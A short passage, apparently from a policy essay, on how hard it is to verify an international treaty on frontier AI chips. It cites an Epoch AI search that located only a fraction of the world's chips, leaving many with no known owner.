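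All the signs except the last depend mainly on work that developers report or officials discover. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an Epoch AI search that located only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. They estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. If many of those chips stayed outside the treaty, the definition could fail even though the reported figures looked good.
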